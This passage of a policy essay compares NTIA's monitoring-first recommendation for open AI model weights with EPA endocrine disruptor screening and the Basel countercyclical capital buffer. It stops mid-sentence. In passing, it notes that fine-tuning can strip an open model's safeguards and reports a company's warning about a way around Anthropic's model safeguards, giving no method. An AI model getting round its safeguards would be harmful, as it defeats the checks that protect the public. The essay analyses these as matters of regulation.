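# Monitoring first and restricting later: what drug, banking, chemical and laboratory regulation show for open AI model weights

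## What it means to monitor first and restrict later

Under a monitor-then-restrict regime, a regulator allows an activity, watches it for signs of harm, and restricts it only if the evidence of harm becomes strong enough. Much ordinary regulation works this way. Banks lend, and supervisors make them hold more capital when credit grows too fast. Medicines that have passed their trials go on sale, and agencies collect reports of side effects that the trials were too small to catch.

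Prior approval reverses the order by barring sales until the seller has shown that the product is safe. Liability leaves the activity unrestricted but lets courts award damages afterwards, so the pressure on a seller comes from the fear of losing a lawsuit. Most real systems combine these approaches. A medicine needs prior approval, is monitored and can be restricted once it goes on sale, and exposes its maker to lawsuits throughout. Proposals for AI in the United States are mixed too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadmap from a business leaders' group that combines compulsory incident reporting, a government power to halt catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes something closer to prior approval, under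 a framework that the government had not published by mid-October.

Monitoring first is unusual in that much of the evidence comes from the activity itself. The evidence is therefore realistic, but people may suffer the harm while the regulator is still learning about it.

### NTIA's recommendation for open weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine its output for a given input. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

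President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on dual-use foundation models whose weights are widely available. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons. The department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for public comment, received 332 replies, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024.

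A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. Mistral, a French AI company, released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Users can remove a model's safeguards with some further training, and the developer does not see what they do with the model on their own machines.

NTIA weighed three policies: restrict weights now, monitor and build the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. It argued that restricting now would harm research and transparency, might drive talent to more permissive countries, and would not remove the risk if other countries kept publishing weights. It also noted that some commenters expected free-speech objections under the First Amendment. It expected a hands-off policy to leave the government poorly informed about risks as they developed. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would cost many agencies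 money, burden small companies most, and possibly achieve little if done badly.

NTIA still chose active monitoring, without restrictions on the systems then available, according to the accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024). The programme had three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if warranted.

An indicator is a quantity or type of event that the regulator watches as a sign of risk. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which the regulator has said it will act or consider acting. NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that sets out the programme, asks the government to keep a file on each risk, listing one or more leading indicators (measures that change before the harm occurs), a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how many people have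 adopted a system. Tests of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, were meant to give an early view of what open models would do later.

NTIA warned that numerical thresholds become outdated. The executive order set its threshold at tens of billions of parameters. NTIA's example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but beat the older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on a number of benchmarks. A rule based on size would have covered Llama 2 70B but not the stronger Llama 3 8B.

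The possible responses ranged from banning distribution completely, to allowing public access only to hosted models, to measures that don't restrict the model, such as controls on physical materials or better filters for fraudulent email. Crossing a threshold would not automatically trigger any of them. The government "should consider" intervening, and only where the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*, called this "a relatively high standard", which seems right.

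"Marginal" carries most of the weight in that test. For NTIA, a risk counted as marginal if it met three conditions:

- it is greater with open weights than with closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models;
- it comes on top of what already published weights make possible.

In mid-2024 NTIA found too little evidence of such risk to justify restrictions or to rule out restrictions permanently. For example, it judged that no model of the time gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It added that a ban would cut off research that could produce better evidence.

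That last argument is weaker than it looks, because NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after developers had built or released the models, and nobody can recall released weights. The leading indicators are the proposed remedy, but they help only if closed models acquire a dangerous capability some time before open ones do. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway".

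The remedy also needed staff and tests that did not exist. NTIA admitted that the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond well if they appeared, and much of its recommendation is about building that capacity. Some of that capacity now exists. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, from July 2026, cites federal evaluators' estimates of how many months Chinese open models trail American closed ones. But simpler facts about the use of these models are still missing. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

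### The worked scenario

NTIA included one example to illustrate how a decision might be made, not to set actual thresholds. In the example, the risk is that AI models let more people make a weapon, and in smaller teams, which makes an attack by someone inside the country more likely.

The example's first indicator is how much training a person needs before the model's help is enough, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The second is how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Evaluators would first red-team leading open and closed models, trying to draw harmful help out of them, and subject experts would judge how much the model had added. The responsible agency would then look up the result in a grid. In the version below, "models" means restricting, for specific classes of model, both open weights and access to closed models; "materials"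 means restricting access to specific materials; and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain closed models on, for example, biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
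| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
| Specialty supplier, light legal burden | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavily regulated | models | models | do nothing | do nothing |

(The original grid uses the numbers 0 to 3. The web version, NTIA's *Appendix*, numbers the key from 1 to 4 and leaves the grid unchanged, so anyone who follows it will read "restrict models" as "do nothing".)

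If someone with a master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restriction, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or those materials.

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells, but it is the only option in two. In those two, the law already regulates the materials heavily, and the model is the only thing left to control. In the other 14, the agency either has a choice or has no reason to restrict the model.

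The grid has two gaps as a decision tool. Neither indicator separates open models from closed ones, although NTIA's test for restricting weights depends on that difference. The grid also has no exit condition, meaning a stated event or finding that ends a restriction. A fall in an indicator might move the case to a milder cell, but published weights do not become less capable, so the fall would probably have to come from tighter control of materials.

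A threshold also differs from a trigger, which is whatever sets off a restriction, such as a crossed threshold, a cluster of reports, an accident or a political decision. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic, in a letter it did not publish, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its closed models Mythos and Fable. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, press reports identified the trigger as another US company's warning to senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

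### Five dates

How quickly a regulator acted depends on which dates are compared. Five dates are enough to describe most cases. The first warning is the earliest report of the harm. The recognised signal is the date the regulator accepts that there is a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to deserve investigation. The other three are the decision, the date the restriction takes effect, and the end of exposure, when people are no longer exposed to the hazard.

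Take an invented solvent that damages the nerves of the people who work with it.

| Date | Event | Months since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | First warning: a factory doctor describes three cases in a journal | |
| January 2006 | Recognised signal: the regulator opens an investigation | 58 |
| June 2006 | Decision: the regulator bans the solvent | 5 |
| January 2007 | Restriction in force: sales stop | 7 |
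| December 2011 | End of exposure: the last workshops use up their stock | 59 |

The regulator can truthfully report that it decided within five months of recognising the signal. A trade union can reply, also correctly, that the decision took 63 months from the doctor's article and that workers went on breathing the fumes for nearly eleven years. With a second solvent, the regulator might take 20 months from signal to decision, but exposure might end only 36 months after the first warning. The second case would be four times slower by the regulator's measure, even though the workers' exposure would end more than seven years sooner.

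People usually identify the first warning in hindsight, which makes regulators look slow. In March 2001 the doctor's article was one of many, the rest of which came to nothing, and a regulator who acted on all of them would have banned a lot of harmless products. Collections of past cases also make regulators look effective, because they tend to leave out harms that never led to a restriction and so have no decision date to record.

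The fifth date may never arrive for open weights. Anthropic responded to the June order by disabling Mythos and Fable for every user, but nobody can disable weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### Two kinds of error, and who has to prove what

A false alarm is a restriction imposed for a harm that later evidence does not support. A missed warning is a real harm that the indicator did not show, or that it showed but no one acted on. Changing the threshold for flagging a product reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 products are harmful, and that a sensitive threshold flags 9 of them along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A regulator who restricted every flagged product would restrict 9 harmful products and about 50 harmless ones. A stricter threshold might flag only 1 per cent of the harmless products, or about 10, but it might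 also miss 4 of the harmful ones. When real harms are rare, most flags will be wrong, so regulators usually investigate a signal before deciding whether to restrict a product.

False alarms are also harder to count than missed warnings, because once a product has left the market, few people keep collecting data that might show it was safe.

The default is whether an activity is permitted or restricted while the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof determines who must show what before a restriction begins or an activity may continue. The two usually go together, so where the default is permission, the regulator has to prove harm. But a policy can separate them. NTIA kept permission as the default and left the government to show that the risks outweighed the benefits, yet it was willing to require developers to submit to audits, which moves some of the work of producing evidence onto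 them.

The US still allows developers to publish model weights by default. In August 2026 the White House told leading AI companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In November officials were discussing whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the developers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. An order made public in October bars DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The order limits what agencies may run but does not restrict publishing weights.

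### Where the precedents come from

NTIA's programme for open weights has no long track record, so evidence about how such regimes perform has to come from older fields. The useful fields are those in which a regulator had to do part of the job NTIA describes and left a dated record of it. These fields differ most in what the regulator monitors.

Banking supervisors watch numerical indicators. For example, they can track the growth of credit relative to the size of the economy every quarter and set in advance the value at which banks should build up extra capital. Drug and vaccine regulators depend heavily on case reports, in which a doctor or patient describes an illness that followed a treatment. These reports have no comparison group, so somebody has to judge whether the treatment caused the illness, and a handful of reports about a very rare illness can matter more than hundreds about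 a common one.

Chemicals regulators rely more on laboratory tests, which can reveal a hazard before anyone falls ill. The tests take time, and the law has to specify who orders them, who pays for them, and how much proof a ban requires. The remaining kind of evidence, accidents, comes from research on dangerous pathogens, where a sample may escape or be mislaid. Such accidents aren't measured on a scale, so regulators can't set a threshold for them in advance, and a single one can prompt a restriction that years of warnings did not.

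The fields also differ in how much a late restriction can help. A bank supervisor can change a capital requirement, and a company can recall a batch of vaccine, but asbestos stays in a building for decades after a ban on selling it.

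## Collecting the evidence: the EPA's endocrine disruptor screening

The first step in NTIA's programme is to collect evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been working on the same step since 1996 for chemicals that interfere with hormones.

An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that mimics, blocks or otherwise disturbs hormones, which glands release into the blood to control growth, reproduction and metabolism. Small disturbances at a sensitive time, such as pregnancy, can have lasting effects. The EPA Office of Inspector General lists infertility, breast cancer and learning disabilities among the possible effects in *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). These conditions have many other causes and may appear years after the exposure, so regulators have to rely more on laboratory tests than case reports.

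Congress ordered EPA to set up such testing in the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996. EPA had to develop a way to screen substances for effects in people like those of natural estrogen, the main female sex hormone, and provide for testing all pesticide chemicals, including "inert" ingredients such as solvents. It had to start the programme by August 1999 and report to Congress by August 2000. In *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), EPA counts both deadlines as met, because it announced the programme in 1998 and Congress set no deadline for finishing it.

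Companies could keep selling their pesticides in the meantime. EPA has to approve each pesticide before sale and review it every 15 years, but by default it did not restrict products already on the market over their possible endocrine effects.

### Thirteen years to the first test order

In October 1996 EPA set up an advisory committee with members from industry, government, academia, and environmental, health and worker safety groups. The committee reported in August 1998, and EPA adopted its main proposals, which went well beyond Congress's requirement to screen pesticides for estrogen-like effects in humans. The proposals also covered androgens (male sex hormones), thyroid hormones, wildlife, and chemicals other than pesticides.

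EPA agreed because these three hormone systems were among the best studied in vertebrates, which have about 50 known hormones, and because harm to wildlife can warn of harm to people. But the wider scope required more tests, and Congress had asked for validated ones. To validate a test, researchers have to show that it measures what it is supposed to and gives consistent results in different laboratories.

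That took most of the next decade. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) lists a subcommittee on methods in 2001, a committee that replaced it in 2004, and an outside review of the proposed tests in March 2008. Choosing which chemicals to test first took more than six years, from a proposed selection method in December 2002 to a final list of 67 in April 2009. On 29 October 2009, 13 years after the Act passed, EPA issued its first test orders, which require a manufacturer to run tests and submit the results.

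### What the two tiers measure

EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023) lists the 11 tests, or assays, that make up Tier 1, the screening stage. Five use cells or tissue outside a living animal. Some of these measure whether a chemical attaches to a hormone receptor, the protein through which a hormone acts on a cell, and others measure whether it changes hormone production. The other six use live animals. Laboratories check, for example, whether a chemical makes a rat's uterus grow as estrogen would, whether it makes young rats reach puberty earlier or later, and whether it disturbs the change from tadpole to frog, which thyroid hormones control.

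A positive result shows that a chemical may interact with hormones. When EPA published its results in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments*, it warned that a positive result does not mean the chemical is an endocrine disruptor. An animal's body may compensate for the interaction, or the effect may occur only at doses that nobody encounters outside a laboratory.

Tier 2 tests measure whether a chemical causes harm and the dose at which the harm begins. They are slower and more expensive because laboratories must expose animals over long periods, sometimes across two generations, and examine the offspring. The species include rats, frogs, birds and a small fish called the medaka.

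EPA staff decide which chemicals go on to Tier 2 by weighing the Tier 1 assay results together with other data, such as published studies and general toxicity tests. They judge whether the evidence for an interaction outweighs the evidence against it. This arrangement makes sense as long as both tiers run, because Tier 2 testing will clear the chemicals that Tier 1 flagged wrongly. With Tier 1 alone, EPA has a list of suspected chemicals but no good grounds for either restricting them or ending its inquiry.

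### From 10,000 chemicals to two orders

| Stage | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| In scope | about 10,000 |
| Pesticides among them, 2020 | 1,315 |
| Tier 1 test orders, from October 2009 | 67 |
| Tier 1 results, 2015 | 52 |
| Recommended for Tier 2, 2015 | 18 |
| Tier 2 orders by early 2021 | 2 for human health, none for wildlife |
| Tier 2 human health results received by mid-2021 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 67 chemicals dropped out before there were any test results. Cowles and Dix (2015), in *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, count 762 orders for the 67 chemicals, since most had several makers. Companies cancelled eight of the pesticides, and the makers of seven inert ingredients "opted out", mostly by leaving the pesticide market. The demand for tests may therefore have taken more chemicals out of use than the results did. Nobody knows whether any of the 15 was harmful.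 A company might well give up a product with small sales rather than pay to test it.

Of the 52 chemicals with results, 20 gave no evidence of interacting with hormones. Another 14 showed a possible interaction, but EPA already had enough data to conclude that they posed no risk. That left 18 for Tier 2, and 17 of them needed wildlife tests.

The screening programme is meant to lead to restrictions. In 2011 the Inspector General reported that EPA had not yet determined whether any chemical was an endocrine disruptor, and the 2021 audit records no restriction that followed from a screening result. The closest case came in August 2024, when EPA issued an emergency order suspending DCPA, a weedkiller and one of the 18, because of the danger to thyroid hormones in unborn babies. The key evidence was a thyroid study of the kind EPA had recommended for DCPA after Tier 1. But EPA had already demanded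 that study in 2013 under its general pesticide powers, so the suspension owes little to the screening programme.

The House Appropriations Committee told EPA to publish a second list of chemicals by October 2010 and to issue 25 test orders a year from it. EPA published the list, of 109 chemicals, in June 2013, but had issued no test orders from it by February 2021.

Meanwhile the backlog grew. The United States had about 890 registered pesticides in 1999 and 1,315 in 2020, while EPA finished Tier 1 for 52 chemicals. Screening the pesticides on the 2020 register in successive batches of that size would have taken EPA more than 140 years.

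### What the auditors found

In 2011 the EPA's Inspector General recommended that the screening programme have a management plan, performance measures and annual reviews. The EPA agreed, and its 2014 plan included performance measures, but it did not keep this up. In 2021 the Inspector General found that managers had never finished a 2018 draft of the next plan, that the programme had no current performance measures, and that no one could produce a document from an annual review. The programme had about four full-time staff, although its $7.5 million budget could have supported at least seven. One employee told the auditors that earlier leaders had instructed staff to act as if the programme had lost its funding, although Congress was still funding it.

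The auditors also found that EPA had changed its criteria after seeing the data. EPA had published guidance on weighing Tier 1 evidence in 2011 and applied it in 2015. Later leaders had the data reassessed using a new method that had not gone through public comment or outside scientific review. They applied it only to the 17 chemicals that had been judged to need wildlife tests, and the draft reassessment concluded that none of them did.

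The Inspector General said that this could give an appearance of bias. That understates the problem, because a reassessment confined to positive results can only shorten the list. A fair one would also have re-examined the other 35 chemicals, some of which might have been added to the list. The draft's conclusion lasted until November 2023, when EPA again recommended more testing for 17 chemicals, eight years after its first recommendation, and left the matter for "future EDSP updates".

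### Do ordinary pesticide reviews fill the gap?

EPA rejected the auditors' statement that it had made no meaningful progress. It replied that it had used endocrine-related effects in its risk assessments for over 100 pesticides and already held some Tier 2 data on human health for hundreds. The audit itself reports that between August 1999 and September 2009, EPA regulated 79 of the 1,095 pesticides under review on the basis of endocrine effects. This helps EPA's case because it shows that the agency was doing some of this work outside the screening programme.

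The scientific argument is also reasonable, within limits. In 1998 EPA updated the two-generation rat study that it requires for new conventional pesticides, and Tier 2 uses the same study to assess estrogen and androgen effects in humans. Since a Tier 2 result overrides a Tier 1 result, a pesticide with a good updated study does not need Tier 1 screening for those hormones. EPA adds that it bases exposure limits on the most sensitive effect it finds, so if a pesticide damages the liver at a lower dose than it disturbs hormones, a limit set to protect the liver also prevents the hormonal effects.

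But this second argument works only if somebody has measured both doses. Suppose a pesticide damages rats' livers at doses of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight or more. If it disturbs their hormones only at 50 milligrams or more, a limit based on the liver damage covers both effects. If it disturbs them at as little as 2 milligrams, that limit may be too high. A regulator who has only the liver data can't tell which case applies.

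EPA's figures show how often the problem might arise. According to its 2023 plan, in August of that year EPA had 403 conventional pesticide cases under review, each covering one or more active ingredients, that still needed a decision on endocrine effects. For 86 of them, EPA had the updated rat study or a newer equivalent. For the other 317, or 79 per cent, it had neither, and an older rat study probably lacks some of the hormone-related measurements that EPA added in 1998. EPA's reply is therefore much stronger for newer pesticides than for older ones. The missing studies don't show that the pesticides in those 317 cases are dangerous, and EPA may hold other useful data on many of them.

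### The lawsuit and the computer models

Farmworker and environmental groups sued EPA in December 2022, in *Alianza Nacional de Campesinas v. EPA*, for failing to implement the programme and to test all pesticides. According to the news outlet EHN, a court had dismissed an earlier suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

The EPA published a new strategic plan in October 2023, partly in response to the lawsuit and the audit. It decided to focus on human health and conventional pesticides, leaving most further work on wildlife, inert ingredients and other types of pesticide for later. It would use existing data where they were good enough and otherwise generally demand studies through "data call-ins" under the general pesticide law, instead of the programme's own test orders.

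To rank the 317 cases, EPA used computer models. It had turned to such methods from about 2011 because Tier 1 was slow and expensive and used many animals. Automated equipment runs many cell tests on each chemical, and a model combines the results into a score for activity at the estrogen or androgen receptor. EPA has tested over 1,800 chemicals this way and accepts the models as substitutes for four of the 11 Tier 1 assays. The scores sorted the pesticides into three groups:

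| Group | Result from the models | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity at the estrogen or androgen receptor | 30 |
| 2 | No score available | 126 |
| 3 | No activity | 161 |

The models are fast, but they leave out thyroid hormones, and all 18 chemicals that EPA recommended for Tier 2 in 2015 had shown a possible interaction with the thyroid system. EPA based most of its latest human risk assessment for the insecticide fipronil on thyroid effects, yet fipronil is in Group 3, which has the lowest priority for new data. Fipronil is still regulated, because EPA assesses thyroid effects separately. But a pesticide's placement in Group 3 does not mean that EPA found it has no effect on hormones.

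The parties settled the lawsuit on 12 December 2024. EPA (2025) reported that it had sent data call-ins for 24 Group 1 chemicals between September and November 2024, about half a year later than planned, and promised to track them publicly. Center for Food Safety, one of the plaintiffs, celebrated the deal in *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), but the campaign group Beyond Pesticides (2024) called the proposed process drawn-out and narrow.

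EPA has taken few actions since then. According to its *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals*, by 31 March 2026 the agency had issued one data call-in across both groups, for the chemical tolclofos-methyl, found the existing data sufficient for three chemicals, and exempted two. EPA generally intends to take up the others when their scheduled reviews are due, so more may follow. It is also still developing faster methods. *Tracking the Trump administration’s favors to the pesticide industry*, a page by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes a June 2026 announcement that the government will use more computer models and cell tests for industrial chemicals.

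### Why the tests led to so few decisions

The EPA blames the delay on a lack of fast, cheap test methods, little support from an earlier administration's leaders, and repeated presidential proposals to eliminate the programme's funding. These causes explain different parts of the delay.

Validation accounts for much of the time before 2009. It doesn't explain why EPA then issued no orders for the second list in nearly eight years, when it had validated assays and had already used them on 52 chemicals. EPA says it was putting its effort into faster methods. Waiting for a cheaper test can be sensible, but EPA had begun this work by 2012, and in 2023 the new methods could still replace only four of the 11 assays.

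Lack of funding explains less than it seems to. The programme had $7.5 million but only four staff, so it was shorter of people than of money. Congress had rejected the budget proposals to abolish it by continuing to fund it. Those proposals probably did harm because managers acted as if Congress had accepted them. A larger budget would have helped with the backlog, but only if managers had been willing to issue orders.

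The law also made delay easy. If EPA finds through testing that a substance has an endocrine effect on humans, it must act "as appropriate" to protect public health, but it must use powers from other laws because this section supplies none. The duty doesn't apply until EPA makes that finding, and Congress set no deadline for finishing the tests. The duty also covers only effects on humans, although 17 of the 18 chemicals recommended for Tier 2 needed wildlife tests.

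Manufacturers had little reason to hurry either, since they could keep selling while the evidence was missing. To change this, the Inspector General suggested that EPA consider making Tier 1 data a condition of registering a pesticide. EPA already has a similar rule for new conventional pesticides, and refuses to process an application that lacks the updated rat study or equivalent data. It therefore gets hormone data on these pesticides before they are first sold, while most of the older pesticides under review in 2023 had been on sale for at least 16 years and still lacked the study.

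## Fixing a threshold in advance: the countercyclical capital buffer

EPA staff judged the evidence on each chemical case by case. Banking regulators have tried something closer to NTIA's design, with an indicator and a threshold published in advance.

The countercyclical capital buffer requires banks to have more capital when lending in a country has grown unusually fast. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group that agrees on standards for bank regulators, designed it in response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) includes a formula for converting one indicator into a suggested requirement. European regulators have had the buffer since 2014, long enough to compare the formula's suggestions with their decisions.

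### What the buffer is for

A bank's capital is the funding it does not have to repay, made up of money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Suppose a bank has lent 100 million euros, of which 92 million came from depositors and other creditors and 8 million is capital. It can lose 8 million before its creditors lose anything. The bank has lent out the capital along with the rest, so it does not hold the 8 million as cash.

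Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, where safer loans count for less than their face value. The weighting makes a large difference. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) puts risk-weighted assets in 2007 at 64 per cent of total assets for Italian banks and 35 per cent for Belgian ones.

A fixed minimum capital ratio can make a crisis worse. Losses reduce a bank's capital, and the quickest way for a bank near the minimum to restore its ratio is to lend less. If many banks do this together, sound businesses can't borrow, the economy shrinks and the banks' losses grow. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank (2020), describes the buffer as a way to make banks build up extra capital in good times that they can use in a downturn, so that they have less need to cut lending.

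Banks also have a standing buffer above the minimum, which they may use to absorb losses. They are reluctant to use it because the requirement stays in place, and a bank that falls below it faces closer supervision and suspicious investors. Studies cited in *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks in Europe and the United States that were close to their requirements cut lending more than other banks did. By contrast, regulators can remove the countercyclical buffer requirement, which they call releasing the buffer.

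### From a credit gap to a capital requirement

The indicator starts with the credit-to-GDP ratio, which is everything that households and non-financial companies owe, including to foreign lenders, as a percentage of annual economic output. Some countries normally carry more debt than others, so the formula uses the difference between a country's ratio and its long-run trend. This difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap.

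The trend comes from a statistical method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which finds the line that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (ratio − trend)² + λ × Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

The left-hand part increases when the trend strays from the data, and the right-hand part increases when the trend bends. The smoothing parameter, λ, sets how heavily bends count. If λ is zero, the trend follows the data exactly and the gap is always zero, and as λ grows very large, the trend approaches a straight line. The Basel Committee set λ at 400,000, whereas economists studying ordinary business cycles in quarterly data usually use 1,600. The Basel trend therefore bends slowly, because credit cycles tend to be long. The filter is also one-sided, meaning that the trend for each quarter uses only the data up to that quarter, since a regulator cannot see later data.

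The formula, known as the Basel guide, converts the gap into a buffer rate:

| Credit gap (percentage points) | Buffer rate (per cent of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 10 | −0.625 + 0.3125 × gap |
| Above 10 | 2.5 |

Suppose a country's credit is 156 per cent of GDP and the trend is 150 per cent, so the gap is 6 percentage points. The guide gives −0.625 + 1.875, or 1.25 per cent. A bank with 100 billion euros of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, would need another 1.25 billion euros of capital. Regulators set the rate in steps of 0.25 percentage points. They may set it above 2.5 per cent, but regulators abroad do not have to apply the excess to their own banks' lending in the country.

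The gap is used because it has performed well as an indicator. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, compared several indicators in 2011 and found that the gap worked best for deciding when banks should accumulate capital. Other measures, such as the extra interest that lenders charge risky borrowers, worked better for deciding when to release it. The thresholds for imposing and lifting a requirement may therefore need different indicators.

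The gap can rise even when nobody borrows more. If credit is 160 and GDP falls from 100 to 95, the credit-to-GDP ratio rises from 160 to about 168 per cent. With the trend roughly unchanged, a gap of 2 percentage points grows to just above 10, and the guide goes from zero to its maximum in the middle of a recession. A regulator who applied the formula mechanically would then demand more capital when the buffer was supposed to come down.

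### Few buffers when the pandemic came

According to the IMF paper, about 85 jurisdictions had introduced a framework for the buffer, but only 17 had a positive rate when COVID-19 struck in early 2020. The second figure is slightly high because it includes Germany, which announced a rate of 0.25 per cent in 2019 but cancelled it in March 2020, before it took effect.

The main technical reason is that an old credit boom keeps raising the trend after the boom is over. In an invented country, credit rises from 100 to 180 per cent of GDP in a decade, then falls to 150 after a crash. Because the filter still includes the boom years, the trend may stand at 170 and still be rising, which would make the gap −20 percentage points. Credit could then grow quickly for several years, from 150 to 165 per cent of GDP, and the guide would stay at zero.

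Much of Europe was in this position. In Döme and Sigmund's data for the European Union, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, the median gap was about −17 points, 19 points below the level where the guide starts to rise. The guide was zero in at least three quarters of the observations.

Miettinen and Nier report that many regulators kept their buffer rates at zero partly because they felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative. The Basel Committee had meant the gap as a starting point, but these regulators treated it as a condition for raising the rate.

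*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, by Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, accepts many criticisms of the gap but argues that some critics misunderstand its purpose. It defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and past crises. On that view, the pandemic doesn't count against the gap, because no measure of lending could have warned of a virus. This is a fair defence of the gap as a predictor, but the buffer is meant to let banks keep lending through a shock, so the capital has to be in place beforehand, whatever causes the shock.

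### Rules against discretion

The international standards never required regulators to follow the guide. Babić and Fahr (2019), in *Shelter from the storm*, describe the principle as "guided discretion", in which regulators start from the formula, look at other evidence and then use their judgement. The ESRB (2014), the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, recommended further indicators, such as house prices and loan growth.

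Five euro-area countries announced increases in 2018. None of them chose the rate that the guide gave.

| Country | Basel guide (per cent) | Rate announced (per cent) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5 | 0.25 | Risk was rising gradually, and a small step limited banks' costs |
| Ireland | 0 | 1 | Large past booms and busts made early action worthwhile |
| Lithuania | 0 | 1 | The central bank wanted about 1 per cent in normal conditions |
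| Luxembourg | 0 | 0.25 | Credit growth was speeding up |
| Slovakia | 0.75 | 1.5 | The credit boom was continuing |

Ireland and Lithuania used judgement to build buffers that the formula would not have produced. But Babić and Fahr point out that a rate below the guide may reflect an "inaction bias", and a rate above it is harder to explain to the public. Regulators also work with old data. When Slovakia raised its rate in the third quarter of 2018, the latest available figure for the gap was from the first quarter, and the gap was already falling.

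Döme and Sigmund tested the wider pattern with a regression across 29 countries, checking whether the rate each regulator announced moved with the guide's value two quarters earlier. If regulators had been following the guide, a one-point rise in it should have gone with a rise of about one point in the announced rate. The estimate was −0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below one. The additional indicators that the ESRB had recommended explained the announced rates little better.

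The regression result depends on the minority of cases in which the guide was positive, since it was zero in the rest. The actual rates were also at or near zero in about three quarters of the observations. In these cases, a regulator who kept the rate at zero because the gap was negative would look the same as one who ignored the gap and didn't want to act. So the regression doesn't contradict the IMF paper's account of regulators who felt held back, but it does show that the guide did not determine the actual rate when the guide was positive.

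Döme and Sigmund cite a 2022 study by Edge and Liang, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, which found that countries with stronger governance of financial stability were more likely to raise the buffer. Faster credit growth also made an increase more likely, but the credit-to-GDP gap did not. Banks and politicians often oppose higher requirements during a boom, when lending looks profitable and safe, so it matters whether the body that sets the buffer can resist their pressure.

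Döme and Sigmund's own results give weaker support for the same conclusion. Buffer rates were about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision, which might mean that banks influence the supervisors they fund. But Sweden, which has high buffers, is the only country in the sample whose government pays for all banking supervision, and countries differ in many other ways that the regressions can't fully account for.

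### Would the rule have worked before 2008?

Döme and Sigmund also estimate how much extra capital EU banks would have built up if regulators had applied the guide strictly before the financial crisis. They calculated each country's gap for 2004 to 2006, converted it into a buffer rate, and multiplied the rate by an estimate of banks' risk-weighted assets. The total is about 289 billion euros (287 billion in the paper's detailed table), more than the roughly 240 billion that governments spent supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017.

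If this were right, it would be strong evidence for a binding rule. But the total appears to contain a currency error. The country table, whose amounts are supposed to be in euros, puts Hungarian banks' lending at 11.3 trillion, more than seven times the figure for Spain. That is a plausible amount in Hungarian forints and an impossible one in euros. The Danish, Swedish and Czech figures look wrong in the same way. Converting all four at approximate exchange rates for the end of 2006 changes the result completely:

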